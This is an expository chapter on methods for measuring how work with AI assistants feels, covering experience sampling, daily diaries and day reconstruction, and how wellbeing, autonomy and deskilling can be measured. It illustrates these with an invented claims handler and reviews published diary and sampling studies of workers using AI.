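# Measuring how work with AI feels: experience sampling, diaries and day reconstruction

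## Wellbeing, autonomy and deskilling, and the ways to measure them

In momentary assessment, people report repeatedly on what they are doing and how they feel, either as it happens or within about a day. Psychologists use this approach to study work because experiences on the job vary from day to day and hour to hour, as Sonnentag, Neumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intensive Longitudinal Methods in Work and Organizational Psychology*. AI assistants add a new source of variation, since a worker may spend part of a day directing an AI system, checking its output or waiting for it, and the rest without it. Repeated questions can separate those hours. Researchers who study such work mostly ask about wellbeing, autonomy (the worker's control over the job) and deskilling (the loss of skill when a machine does the work that would exercise it).

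### One day, recorded three ways

Marta is an invented claims handler at an insurance firm, whose employer gave her an AI assistant in the spring. From nine to eleven she gives it files and it drafts the decision letters, which pleases her. Before lunch she finds that it has misread an exclusion in a policy, and she rewrites the letter. After lunch the firm's software sends her a queue of drafts to approve, and by three o'clock she is tense and bored. From four she works alone on a contested flood claim, which absorbs her. She closes 31 files that day, compared with about 22 a day before she had the assistant. Her day broadly fits the pattern that the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, describes, in which less effort goes into the first version and more into framing the question, judging the output and answering for the result.

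In its November staff survey, the firm asks, "How satisfied are you with your job?", on a scale from 0 to 10. Marta thinks about her pay, her colleagues, the short commute and a rumour of restructuring, and answers 7. The queue and the flood claim also affected her answer, but nobody can tell from the 7 how much each contributed.

Her manager looks at output, and sees 31 files where there used to be 22.

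Suppose Marta has joined a study, and her phone buzzes at 3 p.m. She reports that she is approving drafts, is using AI, feels tense (5 out of 6) and has little choice in what she is doing (1 out of 6). Her answers don't reflect the commute or the restructuring. The National Academies' *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) suggests that the feelings people report at work probably reflect the task in front of them, while their marriage or finances affect how they judge their life as a whole. If the phone had buzzed at 4:30, Marta would have reported something quite different, so researchers send many prompts.

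All three records are accurate, but they all leave out that Marta has not written a letter from scratch since April and is no longer sure how well she would do it.

Economists also have a reason to want the 3 p.m. answer. They usually judge a new technology by pay and output, but in the textbook account a wage compensates people for both the time they give up and how unpleasant the work is. If Marta's wage stays the same, she is worse off when her work becomes more unpleasant and better off when it becomes less so, but neither change appears in the payroll or the count of closed files. Official statisticians have moved some way towards this view. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life, treats earnings as one of seven dimensions of job quality in its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026), alongside others such as work intensity and "skills and discretion".

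### Experienced and evaluative wellbeing

Evaluative wellbeing is a person's overall judgement of life, or of one part of it such as a job. Experienced wellbeing is how often and how strongly people feel happy, stressed or worried during their days, as they report it at the time or shortly afterwards. The National Research Council panel places both on one continuum, from near-instant reports of feeling to judgements of a whole life, and warns that writers have used "happiness" for either end.

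People can feel bad during the day and still judge their lives good overall, or the other way round. The panel's example is somebody working towards a degree or a promotion, whose days are stressful but who is satisfied with life as a whole. Work with AI could produce the reverse, where a worker finds every hour smooth and pleasant but, when asked about the job as a whole, might say it has no future.

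The definition of experienced wellbeing requires researchers to ask about good and bad feelings separately, and to ask soon after people have them. The questions have to be separate because one kind of feeling is not simply the opposite of the other. Marta may enjoy catching the assistant's mistake and also feel tense about how many she has missed. On timing, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which advises national statistical offices, recommends asking about feelings from the past 24 hours or less, because people make more memory errors over longer periods.

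The OECD adds a third component, eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile. It includes feeling competent and autonomous in this component, and so counts them as part of wellbeing. It is still useful to treat autonomy separately in studies of AI, because a firm can hand a decision to a machine without anybody's mood changing.

### Control that workers have and control that they feel

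In research on jobs, autonomy usually means a feature of the work. Wheatley defines it as the control workers have over decisions within their job. Hackman and Oldham, in a classic 1976 definition, describe it as "substantial freedom, independence and discretion" in scheduling the work and choosing the procedures. An outside observer who knows the job well enough can judge autonomy in this sense.

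Felt autonomy is the worker's sense of acting by choice. Autonomy has this meaning in self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, and Van den Broeck, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2010), in *Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work*, explain why it can differ from actual control. An employee who follows a supervisor's request is not acting independently, but may do the task willingly if the supervisor has given a reason that makes sense to the employee. Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, give the example of a manager who asks somebody to finish a task over lunch. The request satisfies the need for autonomy in a person who agrees freely and thwarts it in one who would much rather go out and feels forced to stay.

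The gap matters a lot for work with AI. Marta's queue is a small example of algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, schedules, monitors or evaluates workers. She might gladly accept it because it spares her from arguing over who gets which file. Or the firm might let her ignore the assistant but set a target she can only reach by using it, so that she formally has control but doesn't feel it.

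A questionnaire has to make clear whether it measures control or felt autonomy, which are easy to confuse. A question about control asks whether workers can decide for themselves which task to do, while one about felt autonomy asks whether their tasks are "in line with what I really want to do". Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues note that a widely used older scale mixed the two by counting a say in how the job gets done as a feeling of freedom.

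For control over AI in particular, *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of software developers, offers a usable format. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) has a single ordered scale on which each level states who decides and who acts, the developer or the AI, and each task gets one level. Its purpose there is to find out how much developers are willing to cede. A diary study could use the same scale to record what they did cede that day. (Writers on AI often speak of the autonomy of the AI system, as that study does. Here the word always refers to the worker's.)

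### Three meanings of deskilling

Suppose that after two years with the assistant, Marta can no longer write a sound decision letter unaided. This is deskilling in the most familiar sense, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) defines as the decline of skills people had already acquired, because they practise them less.

Her colleague Tomas joined after the assistant was introduced and never learned to write the letters. Natali and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition, and other writers on medical training call it never-skilling. It is harder to detect because Tomas has no earlier skill level to compare with. A researcher needs a comparison group, such as people who trained before the assistant was introduced or without it.

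A job can also be deskilled. The firm may stop looking for people who can write letters because the work no longer requires it. This sense of deskilling goes back to Harry Braverman's writing in the 1970s on how employers break work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, a study of older adults' care in Sweden, similarly defines deskilling as the erosion or displacement of previously valued skills. Marta could keep all her ability and still be deskilled in this sense. Testing her would not detect this, so the researcher would have to look at the tasks and the job advertisements. Demand for skills can also rise. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, stress that the same kind of system may lower the skill needed for one task and require new skills elsewhere.

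Medical writers also discuss mis-skilling, which falls just outside the definition of deskilling but affects how one measures it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe it as acquiring a flawed competence that looks like genuine learning. A trainee who has absorbed the assistant's misreading of an exclusion believes that she knows the rule, so a questionnaire about how much she is learning will not reveal her mistake.

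*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses an economic model to describe one way that workers less skilled than the AI can lose skill. When the firm leaves a task to the AI and the AI functions, the worker does less of it and loses skill through passive reliance. When the worker engages with the task, they learn from good output when the AI works and from practice at taking over when it fails. Engagement slows the work now but raises the worker's skill, and so their earning capacity, later. If the model applies to Marta, some of her 31 files could be in the manager's figure because she has stopped engaging with them, and the beginning of her skill loss would appear there as a gain.

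### How fast each one changes

Feelings change by the hour, as Marta's did between three and half past four. Felt autonomy changes with the task or the day, since it depends on who asked for what, and how. Actual control can change as quickly when people pass some tasks to the AI and keep others, though the rules that govern it may stay the same until the firm reorganises. Job satisfaction and other evaluative judgements change more slowly.

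Skill changes over weeks to years. Natali and colleagues describe its loss as gradual and often imperceptible, so the person losing a skill may be badly placed to report it. Practice, however, changes daily. Marta can tell a researcher each evening whether she wrote anything herself, and such reports are evidence about the cause of deskilling long before anyone could measure the loss of skill.

How often researchers ask should depend on how quickly what they are measuring changes. The National Research Council panel notes that a survey every two years may be useless for measuring something that responds to daily events but is fairly stable over long periods, and that questioning a much smaller sample frequently may be more informative.

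### The methods in brief

In experience sampling, researchers prompt people several times a day, often at random times, to report what they are doing and feeling at that moment. Health researchers call this method ecological momentary assessment. The answers depend little on memory, but the prompts interrupt people, and this burden has kept the method mostly out of large representative surveys.

A daily diary is a short questionnaire about the day that people fill in once or twice, usually around the end of work. Sonnentag and colleagues report a dispute over whether one entry a day is frequent enough to count as an intensive method. One side holds that spacing measurements closely matters more than the number per day.

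Day reconstruction asks people to divide yesterday into episodes, continuous stretches of time spent on one activity, and to rate their feelings in each. Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues published the method in 2004. In the version that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises, people rate four positive and eight negative feelings from 0 to 6, and most researchers weight each rating by the episode's length in minutes. In an OECD working paper, Kudrna, Arachchige and colleagues recommend that national surveys use a shortened form, which limits recall errors and the burden on respondents.

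A survey here means a single questionnaire, perhaps repeated each year, in which workers judge or describe their job in general. An activity log automatically records what a worker does in software, such as which drafts Marta opened, when, and whether she changed them before approving them. In a skill test, the worker does a task without the AI and somebody scores the result.

| Method | What the researcher asks or collects | When | How far back memory must reach |
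|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | What are you doing, are you using AI, how do you feel right now? | Several times a day, often at random | Moments |
| Daily diary | How was today: AI use, mood, strain, sense of choice | Once or twice a day, often for a week or more | Some hours, at most a day |
| Day reconstruction | Yesterday's episodes, and the feelings in each | The following day | About a day |
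| Survey | Overall judgements, such as job satisfaction from 0 to 10 | Once, or every year or so | Weeks or months, or no fixed period |
| Activity log | Actions and times, with no questions | Continuously | Not at all |
| Skill test | Performance on a task without AI | Ideally before the AI arrives and again months later | Not at all |

A quick hybrid method is to ask about yesterday in a survey. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes a set of nine such items, the first four of which ask how much of yesterday, on a scale from 0 to 10, people felt happy, worried, calm and sad. People have to recall only one day, and all nine items together take about three minutes. But the OECD advises against using them in samples of fewer than 2,000 people, and would prefer 5,000, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large sample averages this out. A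 researcher with access to only 150 claims handlers has to ask each of them again on other days.

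## Experience sampling: asking workers at random moments

A researcher with 150 claims handlers can prompt each of them five times a day for ten working days, for a total of 7,500 prompts. A single handler can then supply up to 50 reports, some about hours with the AI assistant and others about hours without it. The researcher can compare these two sets of reports from the same person, as well as compare that person with colleagues.

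### When to prompt

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi describes the basic procedure in *Finding Flow*. A pager or watch goes off at a random moment in each two-hour stretch of the day. Participants write down where they are, what they are doing, what they are thinking about and who is with them, then rate their state of mind on several numerical scales. His Chicago laboratory collected about 70,000 of these reports from some 2,300 people.

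Prompts arrive at random times so that they sample each activity in proportion to the time it takes. If Marta spends a quarter of her day approving drafts, about a quarter of her prompts will reach her while she does it, and her average rating estimates how the whole day felt. Drawing one random time in each block, instead of five from anywhere in the day, prevents all the prompts from falling before ten o'clock and keeps her from planning around the next one.

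Prompts at fixed intervals make it easier to analyse how one moment affects the next, because the gaps are equal. But people learn to expect them, and a prompt at eleven every day may always arrive during the same team meeting. Many researchers compromise by adding a little randomness to a regular schedule. The tutorial *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* uses data from 211 office workers whose app prompted them every 90 minutes, give or take ten minutes, from 10:30 to 18:15 on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday.

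In the event-triggered version, workers report when a particular kind of event occurs. A worker may start the report herself, for example after each difficult phone call, or a device may detect the event and prompt her. *GLOSS* (2025), a paper on using language models to interpret sensor data, cites research in which a model predicted stress from people's bodily signals and triggered prompts about its cause. Software that detects when somebody opens an AI assistant could trigger a prompt in the same way.

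Researchers also choose what period each question covers. They can ask about the present moment or a short period that has just ended, as with the office workers, who rated their last ten minutes. *Capturing Flow Experiences in Everyday Life* compares ten prompts a day about the present with five a day about the past two hours. The second schedule interrupts people half as often and covers more of the day, but people have to remember more.

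### What to ask

A prompt has to be short, so it should include only necessary questions, and their order matters. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) used a phone app called Mappiness. Users first rated how happy, relaxed and awake they felt by sliding a finger along a line from "Not at all" to "Extremely", and then ticked what they had been doing "just now". People who tick "working" first may rate their opinion of work instead of their mood. The same could easily happen with AI, because many workers have strong opinions about it, so the question about AI should come last.

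Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, measured mood on seven-step scales between opposites such as "unhappy" and "happy". The table combines their wording with items about the job and adds two illustrative items.

| What the researcher wants to know | Example item | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | unhappy–happy; stressed–relaxed; bored–elated | Engeser and Baumann |
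| Control over the task | "I could change task if I chose to" | *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* |
| Felt autonomy | What I am doing is in line with what I really want to do | Adapted from a questionnaire on psychological needs at work |
| Effort | "I needed to work very hard" | *Manipulation of Intensive Longitudinal Data* |
| Use of one's own skill | How much of the skill in this task is coming from you? | Illustrative |
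| AI use | Just before the phone buzzed, were you directing an AI system, checking its work, waiting for it, or none of these? | Illustrative |

The skill item measures only practice. Ratings of how demanding a task is would be a poor measure of skill, because someone who is losing a skill will find the same letter more demanding than she did a year ago.

### Less happy at work, and more absorbed

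The Mappiness app signalled its UK users with a "ding" at random times. Bryson and MacKerron analysed 1,321,279 reports from 20,946 people in paid work, about 63 per person, sent between August 2010 and September 2011. They kept only answers that arrived within an hour of the signal, since people who answer late may have waited for a better or quieter moment. Users could tick one or more of 40 activities. People were less happy during paid work than during any other activity except being sick in bed.

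The paper's summary reports that happiness was 7 to 8 per cent lower during work, meaning 7 to 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap hardly changes when each person's working moments are compared with their own other moments. After adjusting for whatever else people were doing at the time, it was 5.4 points, compared with 20 for being sick in bed and 3.5 for queueing. The gap was larger for feeling relaxed, at about 12 points before that adjustment.

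Compared with being at home and not working, people were about 3 points less happy when working at home and 6.5 points less happy when working at their workplace. When they chatted with somebody while working, they were about as happy as when they were not working. The sample was young and well off, with a typical household income around twice the national figure. Bryson and MacKerron suspect that work would look, if anything, worse in a representative sample, because people with high incomes tend to have better jobs.

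*Optimal experience in work and leisure* (Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre, 1989), a much older study, seems to contradict this. It followed 78 workers for a week and looked for flow, a state of absorption in which people feel in control of a demanding activity and lose track of time. The great majority of flow experiences came at work, yet the same people were more motivated in their leisure time. Later writers called this the paradox of work.

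Both findings can hold because absorption and happiness are different states. Engeser and Baumann measured the two in the same 100 employees, prompting them seven times a day for a week and receiving 4,504 complete reports. On a seven-point scale, flow averaged 5.28 at work, 5.20 in active leisure such as sport or music, and 4.33 in passive leisure such as watching television. Happiness averaged 4.92 at work, 5.45 in active leisure and 5.24 in passive leisure. People were also more tense at work.

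Engeser and Baumann also had a doubt about how the 1989 study measured flow. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre inferred flow whenever a person rated both the challenge of an activity and the skill it called for above that person's own average, rather than asking about absorption directly. Work usually demands more than leisure, so this definition favoured work. When Engeser and Baumann asked ten direct questions about absorption, work still scored higher, but its lead over active leisure shrank to less than a tenth of a point.

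Higher stakes accounted for work's remaining lead over active leisure in flow. Employees rated the outcome of what they were doing as much more important at work (3.07) than in active leisure (1.73), and the difference in flow disappeared once the analysis controlled for this. When more was at stake, people were more absorbed and less happy. Bryson and MacKerron's data are consistent with this. Among moments when people were equally relaxed, the happiness gap between work and other activities fell to 0.8 points. That comparison probably overstates the role of stress, since feeling relaxed is part of feeling good.

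If an assistant took over the hardest part of each claim, Marta might be calmer but less absorbed, and a researcher who asked only about mood would record an improvement.

### Separating the worker from the moment

Suppose that workers who use AI a lot report worse moods. They may feel worse because of the AI, or the firm may have given it to the people with the dullest jobs. Repeated reports let a researcher pull these apart by splitting each person's AI use into two numbers. The first is the person's own average, and the second is how far a given report lies above or below it. The model is

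mood*ᵢₜ* = *a* + *w* × (AI*ᵢₜ* − average AI*ᵢ*) + *b* × (average AI*ᵢ*) + *uᵢ* + *eᵢₜ*

Here *i* stands for the person and *t* for the moment or day. The within-person effect *w* is the difference in mood between a person's high-use and low-use times. The between-person difference *b* is the difference in mood between people who use AI more on average and people who use it less. The term *uᵢ* is how much more cheerful or gloomy a person generally is than others with the same average use, and *eᵢₜ* is whatever remains.

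Two workers and two days each are enough to show why the split matters.

| Report | AI hours | Mood | AI hours minus own average | Mood minus own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A, day 1 | 1 | 5.0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Worker A, day 2 | 2 | 5.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Worker B, day 1 | 5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Worker B, day 2 | 6 | 3.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |

Both workers felt better on the day they used AI more. Each worker's mood rises by 0.3 per extra hour, so *w* is +0.3. But one line drawn through all four points, ignoring who sent which report, has a slope of about −0.45, as if each extra hour of AI lowered mood by nearly half a point. The slope is negative because worker B averages four more AI hours than worker A and a mood two points lower, which makes *b* −0.5. The pooled slope is close to *b* because most of the variation in AI hours lies between the workers.

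Momentary reports usually record AI use as yes (1) or no (0). If Marta is using AI at 20 of her 50 survey prompts, her average is 0.4, and each report is either 0.6 above it or 0.4 below it. These values are 1 apart, so *w* is the difference in mood between moments with AI and moments without it.

Bryson and MacKerron estimated their main results from variation within each person, though pooling everybody gave nearly the same answer. The gap in happiness between working and not working was 8.4 points pooled and 8.2 points within persons. Researchers can't assume the two estimates will be as close for AI, because managers decide who gets it and enthusiasts adopt it first.

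The split removes stable differences between people, but not differences between moments. Marta may give the assistant her dull letters and keep the interesting ones, so that her mood during AI use partly reflects the letters. She may also use it mostly in the late afternoon, when she is tired. A researcher can add the task and the time of day to the model. Sonnentag and colleagues describe the common practice of also controlling for an earlier mood rating. They point out that this control shows that the outcome changed, but not what caused the change.

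Their remedy is to randomise within persons, giving each participant the treatment on randomly chosen days and a control condition on the others. In one experiment they describe, leaders wrote a short reflection about being a leader on five random mornings out of ten and wrote about everyday objects on the other five. A firm could draw lots each morning to decide whether Marta uses the assistant. The effects of one day may spill into the next, for instance if she copies the structure of yesterday's AI draft. Sonnentag and colleagues suggest adding the previous day's condition to the model, though spillovers that build up over several days are harder to detect.

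Asking people about a behaviour repeatedly may change it. Someone who has to report five times a day whether she is using AI may start to use it more, or feel watched when she does.

### Too few moments with AI

Suppose Marta uses the AI assistant for one hour of an eight-hour day. Each random prompt has a one in eight chance of reaching her during that hour, so five prompts a day will catch her using it about 0.6 times a day on average. After ten working days, the researcher has about six reports on work with AI and 44 on work without it.

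Engeser and Baumann's figures imply that one person's happiness ratings typically lie about 0.8 points from that person's average. With six reports during AI use and 44 at other times, one worker's difference in happiness can therefore be estimated only to within about 0.7 points either way. That margin is larger than the 0.5-point difference between work and active leisure in their study. Averaging over 100 workers would narrow it to about 0.07, if the effect of AI were much the same for all of them. Experience sampling can therefore show how a fairly large group feels while using AI, but seldom how a particular person who uses it an hour a day feels.

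One solution is for each of the five prompts to ask about everything since the last one. The prompts then always cover Marta's AI hour, but she has to remember how it felt.

Event-triggered prompts solve the shortage of AI moments more directly. If the firm's software prompts a worker whenever she has the assistant open, the researcher can collect several of these moments a day. The trigger has to be selective, though, because knowledge workers switch between applications thousands of times a day, according to Vaid and Whillans (2026) in *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events*.

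But the new reports no longer represent the day. If Marta works with AI for one hour in eight and half of her reports now come from that time, that hour counts as four in her average mood. Say she averages 4 with AI and 5 without it. The plain average is 4.5, while the correct figure for her day is about 4.9. Weighting the reports corrects this if the researcher knows how much time she spent with AI, which random prompts or an activity log can show.

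Random prompts also give long sessions more weight than prompts triggered by each session do. If Marta's hour with AI consists of ten one-minute questions and one 50-minute session, random prompts that reach her during AI use will fall in the long session five times out of six, compared with one time in eleven for triggered prompts. Random prompts therefore measure how her time with AI feels, while triggered prompts measure how a typical use feels. The two may differ if the quick questions are pleasant and the long session is a struggle.

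The timing of the prompt also matters. If Marta gets a prompt when she opens the assistant, her mood may be low because of the problem she wants help with, not because of AI. If she gets one when she closes it, she has just succeeded or given up. A random delay after the start helps with long sessions. For comparison, she should also get prompts when she opens other programs, since triggered and random reports may differ simply because of when the prompts arrive.

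A worker may also stop opening the assistant once she learns that doing so brings up a questionnaire. Sending the questionnaire in only a random share of sessions weakens that link. The triggers also don't cover AI use on her own phone, where she may use it most freely.

### What counts as working with AI

Researchers who use event triggers or random prompts have to classify each moment as either involving AI or not. This was reasonable when people typed a question and read the answer, but it is harder when a developer gives an AI agent a programming task at nine and the agent works on it until one.

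Suppose that during those four hours she spends 20 minutes instructing the agent, 30 minutes checking its work and 10 minutes waiting for it with nothing else to do. She spends the other three hours in meetings or writing her own code. If an AI-assisted moment is one in which she uses, directs, checks or waits for the system, she has one AI-assisted hour. If it is any moment when an agent is running on her behalf, she has four. Five random prompts would catch, on average, 0.6 AI-assisted moments under the first definition and 2.5 under the second. An activity log would probably match the second.

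The first definition fits the question of how working with AI feels, because feelings depend on what she is attending to. But the three hours in between are a poor sample of work without AI, because she may be wondering whether the agent has gone wrong or stopping to answer its questions. It therefore makes sense to ask both what she is doing and whether an agent is working for her at the same time. The researcher can then compare active work with AI, other work done while an agent runs, and work without AI.

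Surveys of work with AI should include waiting as a separate answer option. *The Prompt-Wait-Evaluate Loop* (2026), a blog post by one developer, argues that this cycle destroys flow, which it says depends on clear goals, immediate feedback and a challenge that matches one's skill. Older data make this view plausible. Waiting scored lowest on both flow and happiness of all the detailed activities in Engeser and Baumann's study, though this result is based on only 37 reports from outside work. Experience sampling could test the claim by having workers rate moments of prompting, waiting and evaluating separately.

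Workers may also report short or hidden uses of AI inconsistently. They may not know that their queue software uses AI, and they may disagree about whether accepting one suggestion makes a task AI-assisted. Researchers can avoid some of this inconsistency by asking about particular actions, such as checking a draft, and by stating how large a part AI must play for a task to count.

### Studies of AI use so far

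Very few published studies sample moments of AI use at work. Several studies described as experience sampling are diaries, because participants answer once or twice a day about the day or half-day. The closest to sampling moments, as of late 2026, is a field study of 22 developers at the software company SAP, but its participants were not prompted at random.

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), developers recorded each task and its start and end times on a sheet of paper for three ordinary working days. They rated their cognitive load from 1 to 7 and their productivity from 1 to 6, and noted whether they had predominantly used AI, so a task in which AI wrote one function and the developer wrote the rest would probably count as a task without AI. The researchers also could not tell from the sheet whether a developer had filled it in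 after each task or all at once at the end of the day.

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), the developers logged 445 tasks, 120 of them with AI, and rated the tasks with AI as both more demanding and more productive. This may partly reflect the kind of task they used AI for. AI played a part in 55 per cent of development tasks, such as coding, debugging and testing, but in only 8 per cent of other tasks, such as meetings and messages. Development was in any case the kind of work the developers found most demanding and most productive.

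When Brandebusemeyer and colleagues compared development tasks only, cognitive load was still higher with AI, at 4.72 against 4.14. Felt productivity was 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the apparent gain in productivity may therefore have come from differences in the kind of task. They attribute the extra load to the interaction with AI, which may be right, but developers chose when to use AI and may have turned to it for harder problems.

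The model gives each developer their own baseline but does not split AI use into a personal average and deviations from it, so the difference of 0.58 in load mixes comparisons within developers with some comparison between them. The data still support asking each developer repeatedly. After accounting for the kind of task, 82 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings was between tasks done by the same developer, and 18 per cent was between developers.

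The same developers also did set tasks under supervision, where the workload result was the opposite. Those who used only the code suggestions of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or only its chat reported less workload than those who worked without it. The set tasks were simpler than everyday work, and the researchers measured workload with a six-item index instead of a single rating. Developers may well find it more tiring to read AI-written changes to a large, unfamiliar program than a finished answer to a short exercise, which is a reason to sample real working days.

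Two features of the study limit what it shows about ordinary use. The researchers encouraged all the developers to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, because they needed a steady stretch of use for the wristband measurements. This means they partly determined how much the developers used AI. Taking part also made the developers more aware of AI tools and more deliberate in using them, the kind of change that Sonnentag and colleagues warn about.

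Outside work, researchers have come closer to true momentary sampling. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions for role-play, collected frequent emoji mood reports, along with a depression questionnaire at the start and after one and two weeks. Emojis are quick to answer with, which makes frequent prompts bearable, but they would give an employer little information about autonomy or skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) does cover work, but it surveys developers' general impressions of how their activities and experience differ with and without AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project *Psychological Effects of AI in Everyday Environments* prompts people in daily life to measure their flow while they program, write or chat with generative AI. Its published description gives the method but no results.

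## Daily diary studies of people using AI at work

Most of the evidence on how AI use and feelings change together from one working day to the next comes from daily diaries. In a typical study, people fill in a form on five to fifteen working days, reporting how much they used AI that day and how the day went. Some researchers split the form in two, asking in the afternoon about AI use and in the evening about its possible effects. The analysis uses the within-person model from experience sampling, with days in place of moments. Each entry sums up many hours, though, so if someone enjoyed using the assistant in the morning and was bored by it after lunch, their evening rating will blend the two.

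### Learning and overload on the same day

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work*, followed employees who used AI tools that support people in a task instead of taking it over. On days when employees used these tools frequently, they gained more knowledge, which was associated with better task performance at the end of the day. They also felt more overloaded with information on those days, which was associated with poorer performance and less recovery of energy after work.

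Marta could have both experiences in one afternoon. A draft letter might remind her of a clause she had forgotten, but twenty drafts would give her far more to read than she would have written herself. Shao and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can process only a limited amount of new information at once.

Researchers estimate the effect of a route like this by multiplying the effects of its steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that one extra point of AI use adds 0.3 points of knowledge, and each point of knowledge adds 0.2 points of performance. The effect on performance through this route is 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06. If the same extra point of AI use also adds 0.2 points of overload, and each point of overload takes away 0.3 points of performance, the effect through the second route is −0.06. The two effects cancel, so a manager who looked only at AI use and performance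 would see no difference and might conclude that the tool does nothing, although people were learning more and tiring faster.

The strength of these links depended on a person's general openness to new experience and on how good their mood was at the time. The paper appeared online in July 2024, so participants used tools from before AI agents were common at work.

*Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* (April 2026) also links AI-supported work to both good and bad outcomes. In this ten-day diary study, 173 people in the United States reported how much AI-supported work they had each day and how they saw it. On days with more of it, they were more likely to see it as a challenge, a demand that helps them grow. Those who did were more likely to reshape their own tasks and try new ideas. When they saw it as a hindrance, they worried more about being replaced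 and were more cynical about their employer. People with a favourable view of AI systems were less likely to see it as a hindrance.

*A Dynamic View of the Challenge-Hindrance Stressor Framework*, a meta-analysis of diary studies, sets out the theory of work stress behind this distinction. In the theory, a challenge improves performance but also causes strain, which harms performance. A hindrance harms performance both directly and through strain. If the theory is right, a worker who welcomes AI as a challenge will still feel some strain, and a diary that records only new ideas and reshaped tasks will miss it. Earlier meta-analyses of the theory, which looked at lasting features of jobs rather than daily events, had contradictory results.

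The US participants reported both the amount of AI-supported work they did and their view of it. People who fear for their jobs may notice AI more, and so report more of it, on days when the fear is strong. Researchers could check for this by comparing the reports with activity logs of the hours participants spent with AI.

### Evenings after work with AI

Several diary studies also cover workers' time at home. For *AI awareness and the breakdown of daily recovery*, Yi and Kumar (2026) collected 965 daily reports from 119 frontline hotel employees over ten consecutive workdays, about 81 per cent of the possible total. They measured AI awareness, which in this line of research usually means a worker's concern about what AI will do to their job or career. Employees with more AI awareness found it harder to stop thinking about work in the evening and reported more conflict between work and family.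 The link was weaker among more resilient people.

A diary study needs to measure concern about AI separately from use of AI. A receptionist may spend Tuesday worrying about the new AI booking system without touching it. If the diary records only use, Tuesday counts as a day without AI, and her bad evening makes those days look worse than they would if the system did not exist.

An earlier project, published in 2023, relied less on workers' own accounts. According to Prothom Alo's *Loneliness, insomnia linked to work with AI systems*, the researchers surveyed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks. Coworkers rated each engineer's helpfulness, and family members reported on the engineer's insomnia and drinking after work. Engineers who interacted more often with AI systems were lonelier, slept worse and drank more, but also helped their colleagues more. Asking relatives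 and coworkers guards against answers appearing related only because a gloomy person answers every question gloomily. It doesn't show whether AI made the engineers lonely or lonely engineers preferred to work with AI.

### Alienation and cutting corners

Hai, Long and colleagues (2025) report the most fully documented of these diaries in *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*. They used their personal and professional networks to contact 285 full-time employees of hotels and tourism firms in South China, and 246 agreed to take part. These employees managed bookings, answered customers' questions and updated records, and most of their tasks involved generative AI in some way.

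A week before the diary began, the employees described how much digital skill their jobs required. Then, on five consecutive workdays, they received a form at 3 p.m. about their work with AI and their mood, and another at 5:30 p.m. about cutting corners and about alienation, a feeling of being disconnected from one's work. They had an hour for each form and earned about $1.50 a day for completing both. Hai and colleagues kept the 229 people who had completed both forms on at least three days. These people provided 1,050 days of data, 92 per cent of the possible total.

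All the daily items used a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (all the time).

| Measure | Example item | Average | Share of variation within persons | Typical daily swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration with AI | "Today at work, GenAI participated in my decision-making process" | 3.51 | 29.8% | 0.9 points |
| Alienation | "Today, I did not feel connected to the events in my workplace" | 1.63 | 25.9% | 0.6 points |
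| Cutting corners | "Today, I cut corners to complete work assignments more quickly" | 3.18 | 35.7% | 1.0 point |

The collaboration items measure how far AI took part in solving problems, making decisions, spotting risks, predicting and evaluating information, but not for how long. So an employee who had AI write 40 standard replies might score lower than one who consulted it once about a difficult complaint.

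The fourth column of the table shows how much of the variation in answers came from the same person answering differently on different days. For collaboration with AI this share was about 30 per cent. The other 70 per cent came from lasting differences between people, some of whom have jobs that involve more AI. A single survey can describe those lasting differences, but measuring the day-to-day variation requires repeated entries. Some of that daily variation is noise, because people asked the same question twice about the same day would not always choose the same number. The SAP developers' ratings, by contrast, varied mostly from task to task within the same person, which is a reason to ask about tasks where possible.

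The last column converts these shares to points on the scale. Collaboration with AI had a standard deviation of 1.64, so a day typically differed from the person's own average by √(0.298 × 1.64²), or about 0.9 points.

On days when employees worked with AI one point more than usual, they reported 0.14 points more alienation. For each extra point of alienation, they reported 0.30 points more corner-cutting. On a typical heavy-use day, when AI use was 0.9 points above a person's average, alienation was therefore about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. This would take an average employee from 1.63 to 1.76, still close to "never".

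Corner-cutting rises through this route by 0.13 × 0.30, or about 0.04 points. The score averages four questions, so this is equivalent to answering one question one step higher about once in every seven heavy-use days. Apart from this route, each additional point of collaboration with AI went with 0.08 points more corner-cutting, but chance could explain that link. The effects that the title calls a dark side were detectable across 1,050 days but small on any given day.

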